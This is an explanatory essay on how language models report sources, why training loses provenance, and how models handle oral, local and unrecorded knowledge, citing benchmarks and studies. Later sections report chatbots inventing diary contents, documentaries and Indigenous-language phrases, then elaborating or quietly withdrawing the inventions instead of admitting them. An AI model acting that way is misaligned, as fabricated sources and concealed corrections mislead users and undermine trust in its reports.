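# How language models report sources for what they know and handle facts with no online record

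## What counts as a source for a language model

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people use these assistants to look things up, as they would use an encyclopaedia or a reference librarian. They often ask where an answer came from. The model will usually name a source, perhaps a book or a website, but the way it acquired its facts leaves it without a specific source to point to, as a librarian would have. Identifying a source is even harder when the fact appears on only one obscure web page, or on none.

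### From text to answer

Training starts from a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next token, and compares the result with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more probable, and repeats the process with the next stretch. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in the training text of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developers publish all of that text. Only 1.7 million of those documents belong to the last stage of training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions.

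After training, a language model runs on its weights, also called parameters, and no longer has the training documents. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its weights without being given a document.

An answer can also draw on the context, which is all the text available to the model in the current conversation, including the user's messages, pasted documents and search results. Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by search, and placing them in the context before the model answers. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark built on documents that change over the years, expresses three cases as functions. In a = f(q), the answer a depends only on the question q and the model's weights. In a = f(q, D), the model also receives D, the documents from which the testers wrote the question. In a = f(q, C), it instead receives C, the search results, which may not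 contain the answer.

Many answers draw on both retrieved text and the model's weights. A web page may name the author of a novel while the weights supply the town where she was born. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports a test on two-step questions like this. Keyword search, which had to find both necessary sentences among 200,000 distractors, succeeded on 68% of them. A model with the facts trained into its weights succeeded on 96% when given a single retrieved sentence, which supplied the first step while the weights supplied the second.

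A document in the context doesn't settle where an answer came from either, because models often ignore what is there. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) reports her group's finding that doctored documents influenced models' answers more easily on facts that never change than on facts that do, even though a fresh document would be most useful for changeable facts.

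### Three things that "source" can mean

Suppose a model answers that Paris is the capital of France, and the user asks for its source. The causal source is the training text or context that led the model to its answer. A supporting source is a document or person whose account backs the claim, such as an atlas, whether or not the model learned the claim there. The source report is what the model says when asked where its answer came from.

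Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, separate cause from support with one formula. They define a set of attributions as

A = {(z, s) : v(z, s) ≥ α},

where z is a piece of the answer, s a candidate source, v a function that scores the pair and α the score needed to pass. Everything turns on v. If v measures whether s backs up z ("corroborative" attribution), an atlas printed last week passes, although no existing model has trained on it. If v measures how far s influenced the model's output ("contributive" attribution), the same atlas scores nothing.

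Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether the passages that state a fact are also the ones that most influence a model's answer. They used a model with 8 billion parameters and 5,415 facts. They gave the finished model one extra training step on a single passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Wikipedia sentences that state the fact raised it by 0.52% on average, while the sentences their method ranked as most influential raised it by 0.90%. For about half of the facts, none of the ten top-ranked sentences stated the fact. They also searched the model's whole training corpus. The model correctly placed the origin of the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, but the top-ranked passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. It also correctly named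 Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top-ranked passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. The model seems to have guessed the city from his name rather than learned it from a text about him.

The gap between influence and support narrowed as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, so it may be even smaller in larger models. One extra training step measures what a passage would add now, which only approximates its effect during training. An alternative is to make a model unlearn something and see what stops working, but *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that suppressed behaviour can return through independent facts. For a fact as common as the one about Paris, there is probably no single causal document, since deleting any one page would not change the answer.

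Matching words are weaker evidence than either kind of attribution. The OLMoTrace tool finds training documents that share exact phrases with a model's output, such as a line about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat these matches as causes of the output or citations for it.

The source report is a separate matter. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) treat it as a claim about how the model produced its answer. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of France. If it is given a document that names Paris as the capital, it answers "Paris" and reports the document as its source. If the document is about the capital of Canada, it still answers "Paris" but reports its own knowledge. Both reports sound sensible, but the model didn't need the document in the first case, so that report may reflect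 what was available rather than what the model used. The researchers trace the report to internal state left over from answering, and they don't claim that such reports are accurate in general.

A model can cite an encyclopaedia for the claim that Paris is the capital of France, and the encyclopaedia can support that claim, even though the model has no evidence that it learned the fact there. Conversely, when a model is given a document that says Tokyo is the capital of France and is told to follow it, the model answers "Tokyo" and cites the document. It has then reported the source of its answer accurately, although the answer is false.

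People also lose track of their sources. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the psychological framework for how people judge where their memories came from. As *Monitoring what is real* summarises this account, a memory carries no label naming its origin, so people infer the origin from the memory's features. Someone who recalls the sound of a news story but no pictures, for example, may conclude that it came from the radio. *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024) notes that recognising something takes less information than identifying its source, which is why a person can remember a fact well and be wrong about who told them. The parallel with models is limited, because training text offers few cues like the voice or room that can help a person infer a source.

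### Facts that a model may lack

An unrecorded fact does not appear in any text the model was trained on or can search. A thinly recorded fact appears in only one or a few such texts. These gaps have different causes and different remedies.

Some knowledge was never written down. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes tacit and procedural knowledge in this category, which practitioners use but documents cover poorly. Other knowledge exists only on paper, in handwritten craft manuals or parish registers. Badhe and colleagues note that the resulting gaps most affect regions and communities whose historical records were digitised late or unevenly.

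A model can also fail to learn a fact that is online. A fact's effect on the weights during training is roughly proportional to how often it appears, so a rare fact has a weak, noisy effect that later text can overwrite. Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model completed only 32.4% of 1.2 million facts drawn from Wikipedia summaries. Retrieval can help in such cases because there is a page to find.

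Some knowledge stays off the web because the people who hold it want to keep it private. A community may share a ceremony, a song or the location of a grave only with certain members. These gaps are not errors, and a more thorough crawl of the web would not fill them.

Last come invented things, about which there is nothing to know. To a model they look just like the unrecorded ones. Picture two worlds with exactly the same web, in one of which some event took place and in the other of which it did not. Developers who train on that web get the same weights in both worlds, and the same question draws the same answers. No amount of introspection could tell the model which world it is in. (Published fiction is different. As *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a model may well recognise a city from a novel, because people have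 written about it.)

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined pieces of real names and terms into more than 60,000 new ones, kept only those with no match in a corpus of over 2.3 trillion tokens, and asked models about them. They measured how often models abstained, meaning that they declined to answer or said they did not know. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on the made-up items correlated at 0.755 with those on rare real items and at 0.322 with those on common ones. These correlations are between rates, mostly from small models, so they do not show that a model treats any particular pair of names alike. Jung and Gonen also concede that "non-existent" here only means absent from their corpus. For example, they made up the "Dock Hill miners' strike", but if a real strike at a Dock Hill mine went unrecorded, neither searching the corpus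 nor asking a model would uncover it.

### A bridge with no web page

In an invented example, the people of a village say that their grandparents' generation moved the bridge after a flood, but no web page mentions it. A user tells a model the story and asks whether it is true. The model could reply in several ways, and in each it would be making a different claim about evidence.

| Reply | What it implies about evidence |
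|---|---|
| "Yes, they moved the bridge after a flood." | Something establishes the move, beyond the story itself |
| "No, the bridge has always stood there." | Something counts against the move |
| "A county history describes the move." | A document exists and backs the claim |
| "I have no record of this." | The model knows of no document either way |
| "People in the village say so." | Testimony exists, and the claim rests on it |

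The assertion may well be true, but it claims more than the model has evidence for. The county history would be a fabricated reference, and it would do more harm than the bare "yes" because it would send the user looking for a book that does not exist.

Denying a story because no web page records it assumes that the missing page is evidence against the story, which is sometimes true. Suppose the story about the village bridge has a 50% chance of being true before anyone searches, and that only one such move in fifty is ever recorded on a web page. Finding no page then lowers the chance to 0.98 / (0.98 + 1), or 49.5%. For a bridge in the middle of a capital city, where perhaps 99 moves in 100 would leave a page, finding none would lower it to about 1%.

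"I have no record" is the safer reply, but it is easy to read too much into it. A model cannot look through its training text during a conversation, so failing to produce a fact does not show that the text lacked it. Attributing the claim to the villagers fits the evidence best, provided their testimony is in the context. If the user had only asked whether the bridge ever moved, "people in the village say so" would be as much an invention as the county history.

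### Calibration

A model might also state its confidence in a reply as a percentage. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims prove right. If a model makes 100 claims at 80% confidence and 80 prove right, it is well calibrated on them. If only 55 do, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

A model's confidence figures can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in telling true claims from false ones. This would happen if the model put 55% on every one of those 100 claims, 55 of which were true. If it instead put 90% on 50 claims, 45 of them true, and 20% on the other 50, 10 of them true, it would be equally well calibrated and far more informative. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models are more confident when they are right, by asking them whether a word had come from the user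 or from the model. On a scale from −1 to 1, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.77 when it did the whole task in one turn and −0.28 when the steps ran over several turns. The negative score means that its confidence tended to be higher when it was wrong.

A model could reasonably put the probability that the bridge was moved at 60% and the probability that a document records the move near zero. Checking whether the 60% is well calibrated requires many similar claims and someone who knows which are true. For unrecorded facts, that person is more likely to be found in the village than online.

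## Oral and local knowledge missing from the training text

The villagers in the invented example know what happened to their bridge, but no developer could have collected this as text. The same is true of a lot of real knowledge.

### How knowledge stays out of the text

Some knowledge exists only in speech. Bengaluru, in southern India, once relied on a chain of lakes for water. A community called the Neeruganti controlled the flow, cleared the feeder channels and advised farmers on which crops the rains would support. The city later turned to distant dams and boreholes. People who now restore the lakes ask Neeruganti elders for advice because nobody has written down what the elders know. Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who studies AI systems at Cornell University, describes this in *Holes in the web*, an essay published in Aeon in October 2025. He also spoke to an architect who had hoped to learn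 how to make a particular limestone-based brick, but the last artisan who knew the method died before the architect could learn it.

Other knowledge exists only on paper. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (Tsutsumi and Jinnai, 2025) looks at yokai, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folklore. Japan's National Diet Library holds about 5,590 digital records on yokai and about 10,800 books and articles on them that have not been digitized.

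A fact may also be online, but in a language that hardly appears there. Common Crawl is one of the largest public collections of web pages used to train models. Aeon reports that English makes up 44% of it, although only about 20% of the world's people speak English. Hindi is spoken by 7.5% of the world's people but makes up 0.2% of the text. Tamil has more than 86 million speakers and makes up 0.04%. These figures measure text rather than facts, and an English page may state something that Tamil speakers know. Still, they suggest that training data includes little of what people write in Tamil.

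When a language has little text, a model may blur the differences between its dialects. Four dialect communities of the Seediq, an Indigenous people of Taiwan, share a single language label. Diff's *The First Step Toward Ethical AI* (2026) describes a workshop where participants asked the chatbot Grok to consult the Seediq Wikipedia and translate a paragraph from Chinese into Seediq. Community members found the result understandable, apart from some odd grammar and wording. On closer reading, they saw that it mixed features of different dialects, so the paragraph as a whole matched no community's speech. The organisers couldn't tell whether a vague request or the retrieval system caused the mixing.

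Communities also withhold knowledge on purpose. Some Indigenous knowledge is sacred, and people share it only with permission or in certain situations, according to teaching material from Abbotsford School District (2025) in British Columbia. West Vancouver Schools' *AI and Indigenous Learning* (2025) advises that a person who passes on a teaching should say which Nation it comes from, who taught it to them and who gave them permission to share it, which an academic citation has no place for. If someone posts the teaching online without these details, a model can learn the words but not where they came from or who gave permission to share them.

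Many people who work on Indigenous languages and AI want to decide for themselves what goes into AI systems. Shani Gwin, a Métis entrepreneur in Edmonton, built a tool that detects inaccurate descriptions of Indigenous peoples. She told CityNews that it would not give away traditional teachings (*'Create change:' Why these Indigenous entrepreneurs are leaning into AI*, 2026). In Nunavik, northern Quebec, the non-profit Heritage Lab built a speech tool for Inuktitut from 35,000 voice samples by six fluent speakers. Its vice-president, Natasha Ita MacDonald, told Ha-Shilth-Sa that the system fits in a briefcase, keeps its data in the community and gives very few people full access (*How AI can help save Indigenous Languages*, 2026). She said that the US military and the Chinese government had asked to use the data.

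Davin, Dornburg and Francis (2026) surveyed 91 people at a Cherokee community celebration in June 2026 for their paper *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?* Opponents of using generative AI to teach the language outnumbered supporters four to one. The most common written objection was the environmental cost of data centres. Respondents also worried that companies would train future models on whatever people typed in. The survey reached only people who attended one event, so its results can't be generalized to all Cherokee speakers.

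Wikipedia also requires its editors to rely on published sources, which excludes an elder's account until someone publishes it. In 2011, members of a project supported by the Wikimedia Foundation recorded interviews in India and South Africa and cited the recordings in Wikipedia articles, but the general rule remains. AI developers can also choose to leave out undocumented knowledge. A senior leader of a farming chatbot that serves more than 8 million people in Asia and Africa told Dennison that its answers omit local practices that might work, because the research literature doesn't document them. If something goes wrong, the operators can defend research-backed advice.

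Tests of models can also leave out knowledge that has no published source. When Tsutsumi and Jinnai wrote quiz questions about yokai from Wikipedia articles, they discarded 42 that had no reference to a published expert. This made the quiz more trustworthy but removed the folklore with the weakest written record.

### Dennison's argument and a reply

Dennison argues that these gaps will grow, starting from the link between language and knowledge. One study of medicinal plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea counted 12,495 uses, and more than 75% of these were each known in only one local language. If one of those languages is missing from the training text, the plant uses unique to it are probably missing too.

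Dennison also argues that models can underrepresent knowledge that is in their training text. In his example, pizza is given as a favourite food in 60% of the text, pasta in 30% and biryani in 10%. A model that favours the most likely continuation will answer pizza more than 60% of the time and biryani less than 10%. When people publish its answers and later models train on them, the rare answer becomes rarer still. The researcher Andrew Peterson calls the end of this process "knowledge collapse". Dennison describes it as a risk but doesn't measure how far it has gone.

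One reply is that a great deal of oral knowledge is already recorded, but not online. Dennison's own evidence supports this, since researchers could count those 12,495 plant uses only because somebody had written them down. He also describes SEVA, an Indian non-profit whose founder went from village to village and documented more than 8,600 local practices. The yokai books in the National Diet Library are another example. The remedy for material like this is fairly ordinary work, such as finding it, scanning it and getting permission to use it.

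The reply doesn't address the brick that nobody can now make, or what happens after someone records a practice. Funders question whether SEVA's practices are scientifically valid, and some research institutions have suggested that SEVA pay for the validation studies itself. A documented practice can therefore still be missing from the research literature and from the answers of a chatbot that draws on it.

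### The Wororra archive

The Wororra people of the Kimberley, in Western Australia, have knowledge in both forms. In *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, Vaughan and Woolagoodja (2026) describe Wororra as an oral language. The community kept its laws, history, kinship and cultural practices in memory and shared them through songs, stories, art, dance and ceremony. No single person or place held all of this knowledge, and it lasted only as long as people practised it.

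Outsiders also recorded part of this knowledge. Sam Woolagoodja, a Wororra lawman and the grandfather of one of the two writers, worked for decades with anthropologists, linguists and filmmakers. The missionary linguist Howard Coate wrote down what he said, and the filmmaker Malcolm Douglas filmed him repainting rock art at Raft Point. These notes and films are among the most detailed records of Wororra culture, and they are now in institutions across Australia, thousands of kilometres from the community. The distance has practical consequences because genealogies determine who may speak for an area of land, and heritage records affect native title decisions.

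Vaughan, a researcher at the University of Western Australia, and Sam's descendants set out to gather the material. They used Anthropic's model Claude to read difficult handwriting in old field notebooks, compare genealogies across sources and sort hundreds of scanned files. They say this took hours instead of the usual months. Up to that point, they used the model mainly to access the documents.

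They then told it to answer questions only from a chosen set of published research, verified archival material and records the community had approved. They could now ask about Wororra culture in plain language and get answers that, by their account, came only from material they trusted.

Their report is encouraging, but they describe no test of how accurate the answers were. Telling a model to use only certain documents doesn't remove what it learned in training, and a fluent answer could still mix that with what the documents say. Vaughan and Woolagoodja warn that general-purpose models confuse sources and present guesses as fact. Such models also don't account for knowledge that only people of a certain gender, age or ceremonial standing may hear. The two writers propose a closed system that the community controls, with sources it has collectively endorsed.

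It would still lack whatever Sam Woolagoodja did not tell the people who recorded him, and it would not replace the teaching itself. Vaughan recalls an elder, Janet Oobagooma, growling at her whenever she mispronounced a word.

### Local facts that are online

Local newspapers and town forums put many small facts on the web, often in only one or two places. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Of these, 6,120 came from the census and other official statistics, 4,662 from local news articles and 4,000 from local forums on Reddit. One sample question asks which consulting firm a city hired to review its zoning.

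The count of 13 models includes two that are versions of others on the list with web search added. The prompts allowed a model to express uncertainty. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the non-numerical answers and agreed with human markers on 96% of 200 samples. Numerical answers had to be within 2% of the official figure to count as correct.

| Model | Non-numerical: answered | Non-numerical: correct | Numerical: answered | Numerical: correct |
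|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 32.8% | 39.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 47.0% | 100.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 92.9% | 35.6% | 92.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 52.5% | 100.0% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 91.7% | 56.8% | 100.0% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.0% | 39.7% | 97.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 22.9% | 75.2% | 3.1% |

Without search, every model answered more than 99% of the non-numerical questions, and the share of correct answers ranged from 22.9% to 52.5%. Even the best model answered almost half the questions incorrectly when it could have said it did not know.

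The numerical questions show why accuracy alone can mislead. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered 6.2% correctly. GPT-4o declined most of the questions, so it gave a wrong number on about 34% of them, while GPT-4.1 answered every question and gave a wrong number on about 94%. Someone who needed the median income of a rural county would be much safer with GPT-4o, the older model.

Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 52.5% to 56.8%, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Gao and colleagues' summary reports a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but that figure matches the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash without search, at 43.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with it. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro also began declining some questions. If those were marked as incorrect, the share of questions it answered wrongly fell from 47.5% to 34.9%, a bigger improvement than the accuracy figure shows. GPT-4.1 did better on numerical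 questions with search but worse on non-numerical ones.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers to these questions were correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.43 for GPT-4o. It was close to zero (−0.09) for Gemini 2.5 Pro without search, the most accurate of the models working from their weights alone.

Every question came from a document or an official table, so these facts are recorded, though thinly. Some models predate part of this record. The tested version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, so it could not have trained on the latest Reddit threads, which run to March 2025. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

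Gao and colleagues blame the design of current models more than gaps in their knowledge, partly because size made so little difference. Four Qwen models with between 14 billion and 235 billion parameters all scored between 27.3% and 28.0%. But the researchers did not measure how often each fact appeared in the training text. If a fact appeared once or never, a larger model might do no better with it, whatever its design. The benchmark also has fewer questions about rural counties (3,793), which have the thinnest records, than about urban ones (6,823).

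### Folklore in print

Tsutsumi and Jinnai tested how much models had learned about folklore that has long been in print. They gave 31 models 809 four-option multiple-choice questions about yokai, the supernatural beings of Japanese folklore. Models with extra training on Japanese text generally scored higher than other models of similar general ability in Japanese. Later fine-tuning, which teaches a model how to respond, seemed to matter less. Three successive versions of one Japanese model that differed mainly in fine-tuning scored 51.1%, 51.0% and 53.8%. These results suggest that models learn folklore mostly from the community's own text, although the public models compared also differ in other ways.

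One of the stronger Japanese models did worst on questions about yokai from Okinawa, which was once the separate Ryukyu Kingdom. It got 40% of them right, compared with 60% for the Tohoku region in the north. There were only 15 questions about Okinawa, so three more right answers would have matched the Tohoku score. The test also covered only yokai that already had a Wikipedia article, so it left out the ones that would be hardest for a model to know.

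Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, looked at whether models can keep traditions apart. He asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for 54 short pieces in three Indian traditions. One was the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, which priests sing in front of a painted scroll. The others were classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. A program turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content. Rathore compared two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity,

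cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

The models told the traditions apart. The average similarity between their texts and authentic ones was 0.55 to 0.66 for the right tradition and 0.41 to 0.56 for the other two. But when Rathore averaged each model's texts for each tradition and compared the averages, the similarity between traditions was 0.52 to 0.66. He thinks this suggests that the models partly blend the traditions into one generic kind of Indian story. He may be right, but he gives no equivalent figure for how similar the authentic traditions are to each other, so it is hard to tell whether 0.66 is high. Averaging can also raise the similarity by smoothing out what is particular to each text.

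By this measure, asking in the regional language made the stories less similar to the authentic texts. Similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.47 when the request for the Pabuji epic was in Hindi, from 0.62 to 0.50 for Tamil and from 0.67 to 0.39 for Bengali. A villager who asked in her own language would seem to get a less faithful story than a tourist who asked in English. However, Rathore points out a serious problem with this result. His authentic texts were English translations, and the program that made the vectors had learned mainly from English and other widely used languages, so it may have scored the Hindi, Tamil and Bengali stories lower because they weren't in English. He also ran no tests of statistical significance.

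Missing text only partly explains the errors in model-written stories about Indian cultural identities. Rathore cites work by Bhagat and colleagues in which 108 annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of such stories. The models correctly answered about 77% of direct English questions on the same material, so they often had the facts but failed to use them when writing a story.

### What models supply when the record is missing

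Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan, came across an unusually clean example. He teaches with an August 1944 diary entry by a 16-year-old girl he calls Setsuko S., who was at school in the Japanese countryside and working in an aircraft factory. The entry is about the Battle of Saipan, which had ended more than a month earlier. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, Sand translated the passage himself, and neither version is online.

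In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), Sand recounts asking three chatbots what Setsuko had said in her diary about Saipan. Gemini Pro described her as a typist for a company on the island and summarised experiences she never had. It said her diary opened with a line about the start of life in a cave. Sand traced that line to a Japanese soldier's diary quoted in popular accounts of the battle. ChatGPT made up several lines of quotation. DeepSeek correctly replied that it knew of no widely known or verifiable record of the diary. When Sand asked Gemini and ChatGPT for their sources, both added detail to what they had invented.

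Gemini's inventions also made Setsuko an eyewitness by placing her on Saipan. In the real entry, she wrote that the day's newspaper had reported on a *New York Times* report about the island, which made clear that she knew the news at third hand. Sand values the entry because it shows students how wartime news reached an ordinary household.

Sand calls this a quick test and doesn't draw a general conclusion about which chatbot is better, which a single question could not support. He was also somewhat relieved, since the false answers suggested that the chatbots had not acquired his translation. The false answers are weak evidence of this, because a model can fail to reproduce a text it was trained on. The translation's absence from the internet is stronger evidence.

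Teachers in Australia face a similar problem. Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025), in *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education*, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for a Welcome to Country, a ceremony that only an elder can perform. Copilot correctly explained that other people may give an Acknowledgement of Country instead. It then wrote one and, without being asked, added phrases in an Indigenous language using words that do not exist. When the researchers challenged the phrases, Copilot removed them but did not mention that it had made them up.

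ChatGPT invented a list of documentaries for a lesson on Indigenous Australians in the Second World War. When asked about them, it gave detailed advice on how to find them, and it took persistent questioning to get it to say that they did not exist. The researchers also checked the output against two Australian guides for choosing Indigenous teaching resources, and both chatbots consistently failed basic requirements to identify whose knowledge they were using. The researchers give examples but no rates, so their account does not show how often a teacher would encounter these problems.

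Some of these inventions are now on sale. According to Academica's *How AI impacts Indigenous language learning resources, intellectual property*, sellers have offered AI-generated language books under fake author profiles. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, ordered one from Amazon and found it full of wrong translations. A contributor to *AI* (2024), a page from the University of Alberta language-technology group ALTLab, asked ChatGPT for the ten most common Cree verbs with example sentences and got what he called gibberish. He feared that a seller could make such a book just by asking for a thousand verbs.

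This is an example of the loop that Dennison fears. In a language with very little text, a few false books could make up a noticeable share of it, though they would be negligible in English. A developer who collects them may have no Cree speaker to notice that they are false.

### How historians test oral testimony

An account isn't unreliable just because it is unwritten. Written sources can also mislead, as Setsuko's diary does when it repeats a story about Saipan that newspapers had exaggerated. Historians have methods for testing oral accounts as well as written ones. Jan Vansina, a Belgian historian of Central Africa, set out the best-known methods for oral accounts in *Oral Tradition as History* (1985).

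Vansina distinguishes people's memories of their own lifetimes from tradition, which has passed from one generation to the next. He treats a tradition as a chain from an eyewitness to the person now speaking. The historian asks who told the speaker, on what occasions people repeat the story, and who gains from telling it in a particular way. Different versions help only if they are independent. If everyone in a village learned the history of its bridge from the same schoolteacher, twenty people telling the story amount to one source. Agreement counts for more when two families who have not spoken for fifty years both say that the bridge moved after a flood.

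The historian then looks for evidence of another kind, such as old foundations upstream or a payment for timber in the parish accounts. Vansina also warns about feedback, when people take something from a book and retell it as tradition. He notes that traditions often contain a lot about recent times and the origin of a people, but little about the period in between.

How long an oral tradition can preserve a real event is disputed. Language Log's *The tyranny of literacy* (2025) excerpts an essay by the geologist Patrick Nunn, who argues that it can do so for thousands of years. The Klamath people of Oregon tell of a demon who lived in a volcano and threw hot rocks at them until another spirit pulled the mountain down on him, creating Crater Lake. Geologists date the collapse to about 7,700 years ago, and Nunn concludes that the Klamath passed the memory down by word of mouth for perhaps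 300 generations.

Readers of Language Log raised good objections. Andrew Usher accepted that the story might preserve the eruption, but argued that separating fact from embellishment requires knowledge from outside the tradition. He also asked how many traditions preserve nothing at all, since people write about the impressive cases. Philip Anderson noted that people who can see drowned tree stumps may invent a story about a flooded land to explain them. The Klamath case has the same problem if the shape of the lake could have suggested the story. Michael Vnuk proposed recording the same speaker again ten or twenty years later and comparing the two accounts as a check.

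The bridge is an easier case than Crater Lake. It moved in the time of the villagers' grandparents, so some of the people telling the story may have heard it from someone who was there.

### The charge of epistemic injustice

Some critics see this gap as more than technical. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways someone can be wronged as a knower. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice. Hermeneutical injustice arises when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of a group's experience because that group had little part in shaping those concepts.

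Dennison complains that colonial governments and universities gave little credit to local knowledge, so less of it reached print. If an assistant now treats print as the mark of knowledge, it repeats that judgement to millions of people. His best example is the farming chatbot, whose operators know they may be leaving out practices that work.

The charge of injustice depends on how much credit a claim deserves, and the lack of a written record doesn't settle that either way. Dennison's father took a traditional herbal oil instead of having surgery for a tumour on his tongue, and the tumour disappeared. Dennison says he still doesn't believe the oil worked. A chatbot that declined to recommend it would do no one an injustice if it required the same evidence for any other remedy. But a rule that looks equal can disadvantage people who can't afford the tests, as SEVA's trouble paying for validation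 shows.

A model can leave the Neeruganti out of an answer about Bengaluru's water without any prejudice, simply because they were missing from its training text. Any blame belongs with the people who choose the training text or decide what a chatbot may recommend, since their choices can make such omissions more or less likely.

Adding the missing knowledge can also wrong the people it comes from. Gao and colleagues warn that training AI on a community's knowledge without its consent risks what they call epistemic appropriation. They are especially concerned about Reddit, where people share local knowledge with neighbours, not with AI developers. Their own benchmark contains 4,000 questions made from such Reddit threads.

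## What training keeps and loses about where a fact came from

A model trained on one of those Reddit threads may learn which firm a city hired to review its zoning but be unable to identify Reddit as the source, because ordinary training seldom rewards retaining a fact's source along with the fact.

### How a fact loses its source

In an invented example, three training texts state that a small town's cinema closed in 1962. One is a newspaper article, one a forum post and one a page on the council's website. When the training program reaches the article's words "the cinema closed in", the model gives "1962" some probability p. The program computes the loss, −log p, which is large when p is small. It then works out the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

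new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The next text may be a recipe, and training on it changes many of the same weights. Training on the forum post later moves the weights in much the same direction as the article did, because both make "1962" more likely. By the end, each weight is its starting value plus the sum of small changes from billions of texts, and that total doesn't show which text contributed what.

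The goal of training doesn't encourage the model to learn the source either. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write it as a search for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss:

θ* = argmin (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ),

where zᵢ is one of N training texts and L is the loss on it. Every term in the average measures how well the model predicts the words of a text. If the newspaper's name isn't among those words, a model that could name the newspaper would score no better than one that couldn't.

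A model is more likely to learn a fact's source when the text names it next to the fact. If an article reads "the cinema closed in 1962, according to the county archive", the model is trained to predict "county archive" as well as the date. Models learn who wrote famous quotations for the same reason, since thousands of pages print the line and the name together. A model can learn that "To be, or not to be" comes from *Hamlet* even if the line appeared only on quiz sites in its training data. It then retains the play as a supporting source, but not the quiz sites it learned from.

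Word order may matter too. Grosse's team found that a training text significantly influenced an answer only when phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. If this also holds for sources, training on "According to the county archive, the cinema closed in 1962" would help a model answer questions about what the archive reports but do little to help it name the archive when someone asks about the cinema.

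Wikipedia titles partly survive ordinary training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, took a model with 7 billion parameters, taught it only the format for citing titles, and asked it questions without giving it any documents. On questions based on Wikipedia, 20.0% of its citations supported the claim. On questions about scientific papers, 0.6% named the right paper. Some of the Wikipedia success may be guesswork, because the title of an article is usually the name of its subject. A model that has just answered a question about the Eiffel Tower can cite "Eiffel Tower" without remembering the article. (Models draw on the same remnants when they write references from memory.)

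### Training a model to cite its documents

Developers could change the training so that the model always has to predict the source. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They believe theirs was the first attempt to make a model cite the training documents behind its own knowledge.

The researchers wrote 100,000 short documents about made-up people, with facts such as where each person studied or worked. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of the people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then trained an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, it learned to predict the documents with their identifiers included. In the second, it practised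 answering questions about half of the documents and adding the identifier of the supporting document. The test questions came from the other half, which the model had read but never practised citing.

With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. It gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42% of all the questions. The model could have inferred the identifiers from surnames, so the researchers compared its ten best guesses for each question in 352,000 pairs about people who shared a surname, and found almost no overlap within pairs. With random eight-digit identifiers, which contain no clues, the model still chose the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers.

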